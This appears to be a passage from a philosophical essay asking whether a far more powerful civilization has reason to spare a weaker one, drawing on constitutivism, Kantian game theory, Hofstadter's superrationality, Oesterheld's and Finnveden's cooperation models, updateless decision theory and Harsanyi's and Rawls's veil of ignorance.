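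But the argument works only if the newcomers claim a right. They might dig for metals because they want them, without thinking that anyone is obliged to let them or to stop them. Korsgaard says that when we choose an end, we expect others not to interfere and even to help us when we are in need. People who depend on each other's restraint naturally expect this, but an agent that nobody can obstruct has less need to. It can take what it wants without claiming to be entitled to it.

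### Refusing to be an agent

Korsgaard's approach is a kind of constitutivism, the view that the requirements of reason and morality follow from what it is to be an agent. David Enoch objected that a being could decline to be an agent in that sense. He called such a being a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever aim Korsgaard thinks all agents must have. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero, 2009) quotes a speech that Enoch wrote for the shmagent. Told that it isn't really acting because it lacks this aim, the shmagent replies, "But why should I be an agent?"

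Chess illustrates Enoch's point. The rules require you to move a bishop diagonally, but only if you are playing chess. Someone who pushes the pieces around as he likes breaks no rule that applies to him. To show that he ought to follow the rules, you would need a reason for him to play chess, and the rules don't give him one. In the same way, the newcomers could agree that "agents" in Korsgaard's sense must respect the weaker civilization, and be content not to be agents in that sense.

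Ferrero replies that you can stop playing chess while you consider whether to go on, but you can't stop being an agent while you consider whether to be one, because weighing reasons is something agents do. Even someone deciding whether to commit suicide is acting as an agent. So is someone who says he doesn't care about being an agent and asks for a reason to be one.

*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* defends the view differently, arguing that agency could give agents reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent. Similarly, a parent can have reasons to feed her child even if she had no reason to become a parent.

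These replies may well answer Enoch's objection, but they don't establish Korsgaard's conclusion. Ferrero defends only the claim that agency is inescapable, and leaves open whether any particular moral requirement follows. He also uses "agency" in a fairly minimal sense, as the ability to act on reasons and to ask for and give them. The newcomers can do all this while they plan a mine. For the argument to apply to them, a constitutivist has to show that this inescapable, minimal kind of agency already includes respect for others. If the argument needs a richer kind of agency, the newcomers can decline that kind and still plan and reason.

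The newcomers might also never ask for a reason at all. Ferrero accepts that beings wholly indifferent to agency could exist. He argues only that they pose no problem for his theory, which leaves open that they could be a serious danger to their neighbours.

### Kantian players in game theory

Economists have built a version of the universal law test into game theory, which makes it easier to see what the test implies when players are unequal. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, studied players who care partly about what they will actually get and partly about what they would get if others acted as they do. Suppose I play *x* and you play *y*, and let π be a player's material payoff. My utility is then

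(1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*) + κπ(*x*, *x*).

My degree of morality is a number κ between 0 and 1. If κ is 0, I am what Alger and Weibull call *homo oeconomicus*, and I care only about my actual payoff. If κ is 1, I am what they call *homo kantiensis*, and I care only about the answer to the question "what would my payoff be if the other player behaved as ..." (*Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, 2025). With more than two players, I imagine that each of the others switches to my strategy with probability κ.

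In Lewis's game, players need very little morality to cooperate. If I cooperate instead of defecting, I lose $1,000 whatever the other player does, but I gain κ times $1,000,000 in the imagined part of my utility. I therefore cooperate if κ is above 0.001. The result for EDT is very similar: I should cooperate if my doing so makes the other player more than 0.1 percentage points more likely to cooperate. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) notes that a Kantian concern has mathematically similar effects to a false belief that one's own action influences the other player's. But a Kantian player doesn't need to believe anything false, or to expect the other player to reason the same way, as a superrational player does.

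Now suppose that one of two players will be strong and the other weak, and that each has an even chance of either role. The strong player can pay *c* to give the weak one *b*. Before they learn their roles, each player decides whether to help if strong. This costs an average of *c*/2, because the player has to pay only half the time. If the other player did the same, it would also bring in an average of *b*/2. The cost appears in both parts of the utility, but the benefit from the player's own choice appears only in the imagined part. Helping is therefore better if

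κ*b* > *c*.

With the payoffs of the one-sided game, where sparing the weak agent costs $1,000 and gives it $1,000,000, κ again has to be above 0.001.

Helping can be better even for a player who is more likely to be strong than weak. If the probability of being strong is *q*, helping is better when κ(1 − *q*)*b* > *qc*. With the same payoffs, a player with a κ of 0.01 will help as long as *q* is below about 91 percent. A purely Kantian player, with a κ of 1, will help up to about 99.9 percent.

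If the strong role is fixed and known, *q* is 1 and the player no longer has any benefit to weigh against the cost of helping. Even a purely Kantian player then refuses to help. It asks how it would do if everyone acted as it does, and since it is never the weak one, it would do better by keeping its money. Sidgwick's strong man reasons the same way, and by this measure the newcomers could take everything and still be perfectly moral.

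One might object that the utility function should not apply to agents who already know their role. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026), which applies the function, defines it "ex ante" for symmetric games, in which players start in equivalent positions. An agent could treat its encounter with the weak as part of such a game and choose as though it didn't yet know whether it would be strong or weak. But the function gives an agent no reason to do this if it already knows.

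The model also doesn't show that reason requires any particular κ. A player's degree of morality is part of what it wants, like a taste for fairness, and on the narrow view a player with a κ of 0 makes no mistake. To explain where morality might come from, Alger and Weibull showed that evolution favours a κ equal to the population's "assortativity", which measures how much more likely players are to meet others of their own type than they would be by chance. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that evolution therefore favours self-interest when players meet at random. This makes the result a poor reason to expect kindness from a civilization that evolved on another planet and has only just met us.

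The economist John Roemer took a different approach, changing how players reason rather than what they want. In a Kantian equilibrium, players consider only situations in which everyone acts the same way, and choose the best of these. In Lewis's game, they compare a million dollars each with a thousand dollars each, and cooperate. Roemer proved that for a large class of games, this leads to outcomes in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. But the weak agent in the one-sided game has no move, so the players have no shared action to choose. If the strong agent picks whichever outcome is better for itself, it takes the $1,000.

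In *Universalizing and The We*, Studtmann and Gouri Suresh criticize both approaches for leaving out the agent's own decision to be moral. Evolution or some other outside factor sets a player's κ, and Roemer's players universalize by assumption. Studtmann and Gouri Suresh think a moral agent must be able to choose how far to universalize.

Their model therefore lets players in the prisoner's dilemma choose whether to universalize. A player who universalizes gets the "psychic" payoff that she would have received if the other player had acted as she did. If she cooperates and the other player defects, she still feels the reward of mutual cooperation, which they compare to forgiveness. If she defects and the other player cooperates, she feels only the payoff of mutual defection, which they compare to guilt. Her material payoffs stay the same.

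Players who universalize always do better in psychic terms by cooperating. But those who don't universalize are tempted to defect against those who do. In the equilibrium that Studtmann and Gouri Suresh favour, both players use the same mixture, in which they universalize and cooperate with probability

(*R* − *P*) / (*T* − *P*),

and otherwise defect without universalizing. Here *R* is the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* from mutual defection and *T* from defecting against a cooperator. In Lewis's game, they cooperate 99.9 percent of the time. With the payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 3 used earlier for Gauthier's argument, they do so only half the time.

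Studtmann and Gouri Suresh conclude that Kant was wrong to require people always to universalize. A Kantian would probably reply that they are addressing a different question. Players in their model decide whether to be moral by comparing payoffs, whereas Kant thought that a moral requirement applies whether or not you would gain by following it. Comparing payoffs doesn't help the weak agent in the one-sided game either. The weak agent has no move, so the strong agent can't imagine a larger reward by universalizing.

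## Superrationality between unequal agents

Alger and Weibull's Kantian players imagine that other people act as they do, but they don't have to believe it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in his 1983 *Scientific American* columns, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), that rational players should believe it, at least when they all face the same problem. He called this reasoning superrationality. If it is sound, a selfish agent can have a reason to cooperate in a one-time game with a stranger who will never find out what it did. That reason doesn't depend on later punishment or reward, so it might apply even to agents as strong as the newcomers.

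### The letter to twenty friends

Hofstadter tested the idea by sending the same letter to twenty friends. Each had to phone him with a C for cooperate or a D for defect, and that choice was their move in a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would earn $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected.

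Hofstadter told his friends to make as much money for themselves as they could, without caring whether anyone else made more. They couldn't consult each other or share their winnings afterwards. He also told them they were all about equally bright, hoping this would lead them to the right answer.

Fourteen friends defected and earned $43 each. The six who cooperated earned $15 each, and any one of them would have earned $39 by defecting. At least three of the six cooperated for reasons other than Hofstadter's. One flipped a coin, one didn't want a magazine to name him as a defector, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it. Sidney Nagel, who defected, lost sleep over the problem. He wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, because his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's.

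The magazine's readers were no more cooperative. In the column that explained superrationality, Hofstadter offered a prize of $1 million divided by the total number of entries, and readers could enter as many times as they liked. He received more than 2,000 replies. Fourteen readers asked for a googolplex of entries, which is a 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros, and others competed to define even larger numbers, so the prize ended up worth practically nothing.

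These results suggest that a superrational person should be careful about whom she expects to think as she does. They don't show that the argument is wrong, because it concerns what ideally rational players would do. Hofstadter also later wished he had stressed in his letter that everyone should rely on reason alone.

### What one choice indicates about another

Hofstadter began with the idea that if reasoning determines what to do, the answer is the same for everyone in the same situation. Two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. Likewise, if the twenty friends rely only on reason, they will all choose C or all choose D. Each gets $57 if all choose C and $19 if all choose D, so each should choose C.

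He thought this was true even if the other nineteen answers were already on your desk in sealed envelopes. Suppose the envelopes contain answers to the division problem, and you are about to write 49 when you notice your mistake. You now expect to find 39 in the envelopes, but you don't think your correction changed what the others wrote. In the same way, changing your mind from D to C should change what you expect the others to have chosen. You might then want to switch back to D and exploit them, but if they think like you, they will have had the same idea.

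This works only if each player reasons well and also relies on the others to be rational, and on the others to rely on everyone else, and so on. Hofstadter called players who reason about each other in this way "superrational."

The comparison with arithmetic makes it plausible that rational players will choose alike, but it doesn't show that they can decide which choice is rational, just as a schoolgirl can't make the answer 49 by preferring it. A defender of CDT can say that D is the rational choice, that all rational players will therefore choose D, and that it is pointless to ask how well they would do if C were rational instead. To get from "we will all choose alike" to "I should choose what is best if we all choose it", you need a theory such as EDT or LDT, on which a link between choices can count even though neither choice causes the other.

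Superrationality and Kant's universal law test both involve asking what would happen if everyone acted alike. Martin Gardner, another of the twenty friends, mentioned the Kantian imperative as a reason to cooperate before defecting with regret. But Kant asked what you could will everyone to do, regardless of what they will do, whereas Hofstadter asked what your choice indicates about other people's choices. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) draws a similar contrast with Roemer's Kantian players, who often ignore what the other players might actually do.

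The superrational and Kantian arguments for cooperating can lead to different choices when you already know what the others will choose. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) imagines that you are about to mail in your decision to cooperate when a postal worker who predicts these games almost perfectly tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. Your choice now tells you almost nothing more about theirs, so you lose your superrational reason to cooperate unless you had committed yourself beforehand. A Kantian who thinks she could not will universal defection still has the same reason to cooperate.

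Superrationality also requires no goodwill. Oesterheld describes twenty sadists playing a game in which the payoff is hours to torture a slave. If their choices are closely enough linked, each should cooperate so that they all get more hours. The slave has no move in the game, and the sadists' reasoning gives them no cause to care about that.

### How much correlation cooperation requires

Few players think so alike that they are certain to make the same choice. Oesterheld therefore worked out how closely two players' choices must be linked for EDT to recommend cooperation. Suppose each player can either keep *u* for itself or give the other *b*. Let P(C|C) be the probability that the other player cooperates if I do, and P(C|D) the probability that it cooperates if I defect. If I cooperate, I can expect P(C|C)*b*. If I defect, I can expect P(C|D)*b* + *u*. I should therefore cooperate when

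*b* > *u* / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

The difference in brackets is the correlation between us, meaning how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if I do. If the correlation is 1, I should cooperate whenever the benefit is greater than the cost. If the other player has an 80 percent chance of choosing as I do, then P(C|C) is 0.8 and P(C|D) is 0.2, so the correlation is 0.6. The benefit must then be more than 1/0.6, or 5/3, times the cost, so I should give up $3 if the other player's cooperation would bring me more than $5. If the correlation is 0.1, the benefit must be more than ten times the cost.

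Hofstadter's game needs a slightly different calculation, because defecting gains a player $2 against a cooperator but only $1 against a defector. If a friend matches her choice with probability *s*, she can expect 3*s* dollars from that pairing by cooperating and 5 − 4*s* by defecting. Cooperating is better if *s* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent, so a player who thinks her friends are only a bit like her should defect.

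In Oesterheld's formula, *b* is both what I can give and what I might receive, because the players are in the same position. Only what I might receive affects my decision. If I could give the other player $1 million and it could give me $1, the million would matter a great deal in the other player's calculation but wouldn't appear in mine.

### Players in different positions

When the players' positions differ, it is less clear which of their choices should correlate. Hofstadter relied on the players seeing that their situation was symmetric. *Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) formalizes this idea for games in which all players have the same actions available. An action is superrational if every player does at least as well when they all choose it as when they all choose any other action. Every symmetric game has at least one such action, but other games may have none.

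In the Battle of the Sexes, no shared choice is best for both players. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other prefers ballet. If both go to the boxing, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both go to the ballet, the payoffs are reversed. If they go to different places, they get nothing.

This result depends on how you describe the choices. If the options are "my favourite" and "your favourite" instead, the game becomes symmetric, but the couple miss each other whenever they make the same choice. If both follow the same rule, the best they can do is each toss a coin. Kant's test has a similar problem, because the result can depend on how you state your maxim. Oesterheld notes the similarity but thinks the question of which choices correlate probably has a correct answer, even though nobody yet has a general way to find it.

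He illustrates the difficulty with three people who own different amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake and like the flavours to different degrees. They can send each other slices, but can't communicate. Many exchanges would make all three happier. But if I send you the strawberry cake that you love, it isn't obvious whether I should expect vanilla from you in return, or how much.

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends superrationality to players in different positions by assuming that they predict each other perfectly, and would still have done so if they had chosen differently. Fourny doesn't ask which of their actions are alike. He rules out every outcome that gives some player less than that player could guarantee whatever the others did. He then repeats this with the remaining outcomes until at most one is left.

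In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting guarantees each player at least the payoff from mutual defection. That rules out the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other, because the exploited player gets less than this. Of the two outcomes left, mutual cooperation is better for both players, so the next round of elimination rules out mutual defection.

This procedure does not help an agent that has no move. In the one-sided game, the strong agent can guarantee itself $1,000 by taking the money, so the procedure immediately rules out the outcome in which it spares the weak agent and gets nothing. Fourny proves that whenever an outcome survives his procedure, nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. But taking the money also meets that condition, because the strong agent would lose $1,000 by sparing the weak one.

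### A deal between unlike agents

Agents in different positions can still use the same method to decide what to do. Hofstadter described a case in which identical reasoning leads to different acts. A trillionaire offers $1 billion to whichever of twenty people sends her a telegram, but only if exactly one does. He concluded that each should roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if a particular number comes up. They would all follow the same rule, with a better than one-in-three chance that exactly one would send a telegram.

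Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* applies a similar idea to people who can do very different things for each other. ECL, or evidential cooperation in large worlds, extends superrationality to agents in distant parts of the universe, but his simplest examples involve only two people. On his account, actions that look nothing alike can be analogous because the same abstract method recommends them.

Finnveden proposes looking for a plan that gives everyone a part to play. Each participant must expect to do better by following the plan than by simply pursuing their own goals, given how much more likely they think others are to play their parts if they play theirs. The plan should also share the gains fairly and be one that others would naturally arrive at too. Each participant then does whatever the plan recommends for someone in their position. Because the method doesn't refer to anyone's particular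 circumstances, Finnveden thinks very different agents' decisions to follow it could plausibly be correlated.

In Finnveden's example, Alice can give Bob $5 at a cost of $1 to herself, while Bob can send Alice as much money as he likes. Neither sees the other's choice before choosing. Each thinks that following the method makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If the plan is for Bob to send *t* dollars, Alice's expected gain is 0.5*t* − 1 and Bob's is 0.5 × 5 − *t*. Both are positive if *t* is between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden suggests that the natural choice is about $2.33, because it gives each the same expected gain of about $0.17.

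The example leads to a general condition. Let *r* be how much more likely Alice thinks Bob is to play his part if she plays hers, and let *s* be the same for Bob. Let *m* be the benefit Bob gets for each dollar Alice spends, and *n* the benefit Alice gets for each dollar Bob spends. Finnveden calls *m* and *n* each party's leverage at helping the other. If Alice spends $1 and Bob spends *k* dollars, Alice expects to gain if *rnk* is more than 1, and Bob expects to gain if *sm* is more than *k*. So *k* has to be more than 1/(*rn*) and less than *sm*, which is possible only if

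*r* × *s* × *m* × *n* > 1.

With Alice and Bob's numbers, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25, so they can make a deal. If both correlations fell to 0.4, the product would be 0.8 and they couldn't. Measuring either person's gains and losses in different units leaves the product unchanged, so the condition doesn't require comparing how much a dollar matters to Alice with how much it matters to Bob.

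It also shows that the parties don't need similar leverage. Suppose each dollar Alice spends is worth $1,000 to Bob, but each dollar he spends is worth one cent to her. With both correlations at 0.5, the product is 2.5. They both expect to gain if Alice spends $1 and Bob makes up for his lower leverage by spending between $200 and $500, which would be worth between $2 and $5 to her.

But Bob needs to have $200 to spend. Finnveden's condition assumes that at least one party can make its contribution as large or as small as necessary. If Bob has only $100, and Alice must either spend the full dollar or do nothing, she gains just $1 if he spends everything he has. Since he is only 50 percentage points more likely to do that if she helps, she expects to get back 50 cents for her dollar. A very poor agent may therefore get no deal even if the product is above 1.

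Finnveden lists several further problems. The agents may have to guess what the others believe about them, and about each other's beliefs. Instead of following this method or simply pursuing their own goals, they could also look for another cooperative plan that benefits them more.

### A party with nothing to give

Now suppose that Bob can do nothing for Alice. His leverage *n* is zero, so the product is zero, even if both correlations are perfect and Alice's dollar would bring Bob $1 million (1 × 1 × 1,000,000 × 0 = 0). Alice would pay $1 for her part in any plan and get nothing from his. Oesterheld's threshold gives the same answer, since a benefit of zero can't exceed a positive cost, however closely the two are linked.

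However similar Alice and Bob are, Alice gains nothing by sparing Bob as long as she takes her own position as settled, as in the case of the exact copy that had no move. So superrationality between two agents alone does not protect a party that has nothing to give.

The newcomers would therefore have no reason of this kind to spare the weaker civilization, even if its people thought exactly as they do. Oesterheld thinks the newcomers could still have a superrational reason to spare it, because their choice may be correlated with the choices of other agents who can help them.

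## Choosing a policy before knowing one's rank

The agents I help can be different from the agents who help me. The computer scientist Gary Drescher developed this idea in his book *Good and Real* (2006) and summarized it in a talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009). If my decision whether to help someone weaker is linked to a third person's decision whether to help me, I have a reason to help, even if the weaker person can never repay me and the third person will never learn what I did.

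Drescher thought I have this reason even if I already know that my benefactor has helped me. He compared this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which a very reliable predictor offers me two transparent boxes. The small one holds $1,000, and the large one holds $1 million only if the predictor foresaw that I would leave the $1,000 behind when I saw the million. I can see the million, so I could apparently take both boxes. Drescher said I should still take only the large one, because the predictor shows a full box only to people who would do that. He admitted this was too counterintuitive to establish in a short talk.

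### From a circle to a ladder

Oesterheld based a series of games on Drescher's idea. In the donation circle, each of six players can give $5 to the next player or keep $2. If all six think alike, either they all give and get $5 each, or they all keep and get $2 each, so each should give.

Ordinary reciprocity could also sustain giving in a circle if the game were repeated. If everyone copies what the player before them did in the last round, my refusal in round one passes from player to player and comes back to me in round six. But if one of the other five fails to pass it on, I escape punishment. Superrational cooperation needs only a link between my choice and the choice of the player before me, so it would work equally well with thousands of players.

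The donation ladder is the same game played in a straight line. The first player can't receive anything, and the last player has nobody to give to. Later players can't reward or punish earlier ones, so repeating the game wouldn't help. The players don't know their own positions, but they know that they all reason in similar ways.

Suppose there are 100 players whose choices are perfectly correlated. If I give, the player before me gives too, and I receive $5 unless I am first. I have a 99 percent chance of not being first, so I can expect 0.99 × $5 = $4.95. If I keep my $2, so does everyone else, and $2 is all I get. So I should give, although the player I give to can do nothing for me.

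Giving is better even with only two players, since it brings in $2.50 on average, which is more than $2. It can also be better when the correlation is imperfect. In a line of 100, it is better to give if the player before me is just over 40 percentage points more likely to give when I give than when I don't.

Suppose everyone learns their position before choosing. Player 1 knows that nobody can give her anything, so she keeps her $2. Player 2 can work this out, so he expects nothing from her whatever he does and keeps his $2 too. Player 3 can work out what player 2 will do, and so on down the line. All 100 players end up with $2, although 99 of them would have had $5 if everyone had given. The same kind of reasoning undermines cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, except that here it starts at the top of a hierarchy.

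Oesterheld suggests that players further down might still cooperate. Player 42 keeps his money only because he has thought about what the 41 players before him will do. If he simply noticed that player 41 is in almost the same position as he is, he would expect player 41 to choose as he does, and he would give. Real people might well reason like this, since few of them would follow an argument through 41 steps. But this works only if the agent avoids thinking too hard, which is strange advice for an agent that reasons well. Player 1 would also still have no reason to give.

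### Meeting a weaker civilization

Oesterheld applies the ladder to a case he calls "Intergalactic relations", which closely resembles the opening case of the newcomers. Many civilizations have developed in similar ways but at different times, so some are far more powerful than others. Most of them hide, and nobody knows which is the strongest. You lead one of them and come across a much more primitive one. Its people haven't learned to harness the energy of their own star, and they die of diseases you could cure in an instant. Your advisers point out that its defences are weak and recommend destroying it and using its resources.

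You learn from this encounter only that your civilization isn't the weakest. The leader of a stronger one may be getting the same advice about you. Oesterheld thinks you should ignore your advisers if your choice is linked closely enough to the choices of such leaders.

How closely the stronger civilization's choice must match yours for sparing to be rational depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that a stronger civilization will one day have yours at its mercy, and let *r* be how much the probability that it spares you rises if you spare the weaker one. If you lose *c* by sparing the weaker civilization and gain *b* by being spared, you should spare it when *prb* > *c*. Suppose you would lose a thousand times as much by being destroyed as you would gain by destroying. Even if *p* is 2 percent and *r* is 10 percentage points, the expected gain from sparing is twice the loss.

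The calculation depends on your being unsure whether anyone is above you, not on anyone finding out what you did. If every civilization advertised its power, the strongest would realize that it was player 1. Oesterheld suggests that civilizations might hide partly for this reason, since each one that hides can expect others to hide too, and nobody then learns who is strongest. The weak would lose this protection if the strongest civilization explored far enough to be confident that it had no superior.

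### Following the policy that looked best beforehand

An agent that knows it is more powerful than the others needs a different kind of reason to cooperate. The best-known candidate comes from a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov, *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking you for the $100.

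If you pay, you lose $100 and get nothing in return. But before the toss, you would have wanted to be someone who pays, because the expected gain is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with nothing for someone who refuses. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both CDT and EDT recommend refusing when Omega asks, even though agents who follow them would see the value of agreeing beforehand.

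In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed what became known as updateless decision theory, under which you should pay. An ordinary agent uses its observations to rule out some possible worlds, then does what is best in those that remain. Dai's agent keeps them all at their original probabilities. When Omega asks for the money, it considers what would happen in both the heads world and the tails world if its reasoning led it to pay when asked. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a two-step version. The agent first finds the policy with the highest expected utility, where a policy specifies what to do after each possible observation. It then does what that policy specifies for what it has actually observed.

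An updateless agent still responds to evidence. If it bites into a rotten apple, it throws the apple away, because the best policy already included throwing away rotten apples. Its behaviour differs from an ordinary agent's mainly when what it would do in one situation affects how others treat it in another. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that updatelessness makes no difference when copies of an agent play a game like the prisoner's dilemma, in which they choose without observing anything first. It can make a difference once agents learn their positions.

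This kind of problem can arise without a perfect predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses a card game with the same structure as counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice pays *p*² dollars. If she draws a low card, she can show it and pay nothing. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he will know that any card she hides is high, and she will pay $1 for it. Always showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she pays 25 cents each time. To get this lower average, she has to keep a low card hidden even though showing it would save her 25 cents.

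The donation ladder works in the same way. An updateless player 1 chooses the policy that looked best before she knew her position. If everyone gives regardless of position, each could expect $4.95. A policy of giving unless she is player 1 would gain her $2 if she is player 1 but lose her $5 if she is player 2. Both positions were equally likely, so her expectation would fall to $4.92. She therefore gives her money away, knowing that she will get nothing back. Player 2 can then count on her to give, so defection never starts to spread.

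The same method gives a simple condition for sparing the weak. Suppose two agents will meet, and each thinks beforehand that it has a probability *q* of being the strong one. The strong agent can spare the weak one at a cost of *c*, which gives the weak one a benefit of *b*. If both agents will adopt the same policy, a policy of sparing costs *qc* on average and brings in (1 − *q*)*b*. It is better than a policy of taking when

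(1 − *q*)*b* > *qc*.

A purely Kantian player, with a κ of 1, faced the same inequality before learning its role, but it only imagined the other player acting as it did. An updateless agent, by contrast, thinks that a stronger agent really would have spared it. If *b* is 5 and *c* is 1, sparing is the better policy when *q* is below 5/6, or about 83 percent.

| Prior probability of being strong | Expected cost of sparing | Expected benefit | Better policy |
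|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Spare |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Spare |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Take |

If the agents' choices are only partly linked, the benefit has to be multiplied by the correlation. Cooperating is then worthwhile as long as the correlation is above a threshold, which is 0.2 when *q* is 0.5 and 0.8 when *q* is 0.8.

### The veil of ignorance

Choosing before you know your place is a familiar idea in moral philosophy. In *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), the economist John Harsanyi proposed that a judgment about how to arrange society is impartial if you make it as though you had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. You would then choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", which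 hides their talents and their place in society. They also don't know the probability of ending up in each position, and Rawls argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible.

Both approaches favour the weak more reliably than the updateless condition does. For two agents, Harsanyi sets *q* at one half, so the strong should spare the weak whenever *b* is greater than *c*. If Rawls's reasoning applied here, the strong should spare the weak even when *b* is smaller than *c*, as long as the weak remain worse off than the strong. Neither conclusion changes if the strong agent was always 90 percent sure of being strong.

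But Harsanyi and Rawls wanted to find out what is fair, and to do so they asked people to set aside things they already know. A self-interested agent can ask why it should ignore what it knows. Rawls raised the question himself, since nobody ever made the agreement he described. He answered that the veil expresses conditions we already accept as reasonable when we argue about justice. The newcomers accept no such conditions. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

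Rawls also didn't intend his argument to apply to extreme inequalities of power. Like Hume, he thought questions of justice arise among people similar enough in power that none of them can dominate the rest.

An entirely selfish updateless agent can have reason to cooperate with weaker agents, but only under two conditions that Harsanyi and Rawls could simply stipulate. Its prior must give it a real chance of having been weak, and there must be some link between its policy and the policy of whoever would then have been strong.

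### Keeping to the policy at the top

Many philosophers would say that an agent which knows it is more powerful than the others should take what it wants. It may once have made sense to be the kind of agent that spares the weak, but the agent now knows that sparing them will only leave it worse off. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, similarly argues that taking both transparent boxes is rational because you are certain to get $1,000 more, even though people who take only one usually end up much richer.

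Defenders of updatelessness often reply that updateless agents do better overall. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that an agent which chooses among policies can always choose the policy of doing whatever seems best after each observation. So, judged in advance, it never does worse than an agent that acts on what it observes, and sometimes it does better. This seems right, but the critic can accept it, because the dispute is about whether the agent should still judge its choice from that earlier standpoint once it knows more. Gauthier faced the same difficulty when he claimed that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

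Oesterheld relies on precommitment instead. If you had thought about such problems before learning your position, you would have wanted to bind yourself to the best policy. You could have resolved always to do what you would have promised to do, without making a separate promise for every possible situation. If you did become that kind of agent, you decided long ago what to do in the newcomers' situation.

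This helps only agents that committed in time. Oesterheld says it is important to persuade people to become updateless before they learn something that would change their minds. He mentions other arguments that would apply even to someone who had never thought about committing, but he considers them less obvious and not well established. Not every agent would want to commit, either. An agent that follows CDT would commit only if doing so caused others to treat it better, and committing has no such effect on a distant civilization that can neither observe nor predict it.

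Another reply is that the critic misunderstands what an agent is. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says, "You're all your copies at once." On this view, you are a way of reasoning rather than just the person Omega asks for $100, and that reasoning also determines what happens if the coin lands heads. In a comment on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* (2021), Nesov adds that an agent's policy can determine which instances of it exist, as well as what they do. The newcomers could likewise think of themselves as a policy that operates in both weak and strong civilizations.

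This makes updatelessness easier to understand, but it doesn't show that the newcomers have to think of themselves in this way. They want metals for the civilization that actually exists. They could understand that a weaker version of themselves might have been at someone else's mercy and still not care what would have happened to it. On the narrow view of rationality, it is hard to say what mistake they would be making.

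The case for paying is much stronger in a symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging. Omega asks you for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay gain $9,900 every time, while people who never pay gain nothing. Players 2 to 100 on the donation ladder are in a similar position, because each ends up with $5 instead of $2 if everyone follows the policy. The argument is least convincing for Player 1, who has nobody above them and is the only player who ends up worse off.

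*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating the matter as cooperation with your past self, a consideration outside decision theory. This makes the recommendations easier to accept, since most people think they have some reason to keep their resolutions. But it weakens the claim that rationality alone requires following the recommendations. A civilization that saw no value in loyalty to its past self could break its resolution without being bad at getting what it wants.

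### Which prior counts

An agent that wants to follow its earlier policy still has to decide how far back to go. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* is about where the probability of one half in Nesov's problem comes from. The obvious answer is that Omega says the coin is fair. No coin toss decides which civilizations will be strong, so the probability of being strong has no equally obvious source.

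Suppose *b* is 5 and *c* is 1, as before. Just before the newcomers set out, they may have been 90 percent sure that anyone they met would be weaker, in which case taking was the better policy. Their ancestors, who had only just built telescopes, may have thought they were equally likely to be weaker or stronger, in which case sparing was the better policy. The newcomers can therefore justify either choice by picking which of these earlier estimates to use.

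They could instead choose the policy they would have chosen before they had any evidence about who they were. Each time a strong civilization spares a weak one, the strong one loses *c* and the weak one gains *b*. If the newcomers were equally likely to have been any of the civilizations involved, sparing would be the better policy whenever *b* is greater than *c*. This remains true if one strong civilization meets nine weak ones, because a civilization would have a one-in-ten chance of losing *c* nine times and a nine-in-ten chance of gaining *b* once.

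With this prior and perfectly correlated choices, a selfish agent behaves like Harsanyi's impartial one. The result is attractive, but it depends largely on the choice of prior. No civilization was ever ignorant of its rank in that way, and it isn't clear why rationality requires the newcomers to act as though they had been. An agent might also have been able to work out some facts about power from the start. If Omega had used a digit of pi instead of a coin, and you already knew the digit, it would be hard to say what probability you should give to its having been different.

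A real agent may also never have chosen a policy for the situation it ends up in. *Embedded Agency* points out that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation. In textbook models of probability, an agent starts with a complete list of possibilities, but the newcomers' ancestors may never have imagined that other civilizations existed.

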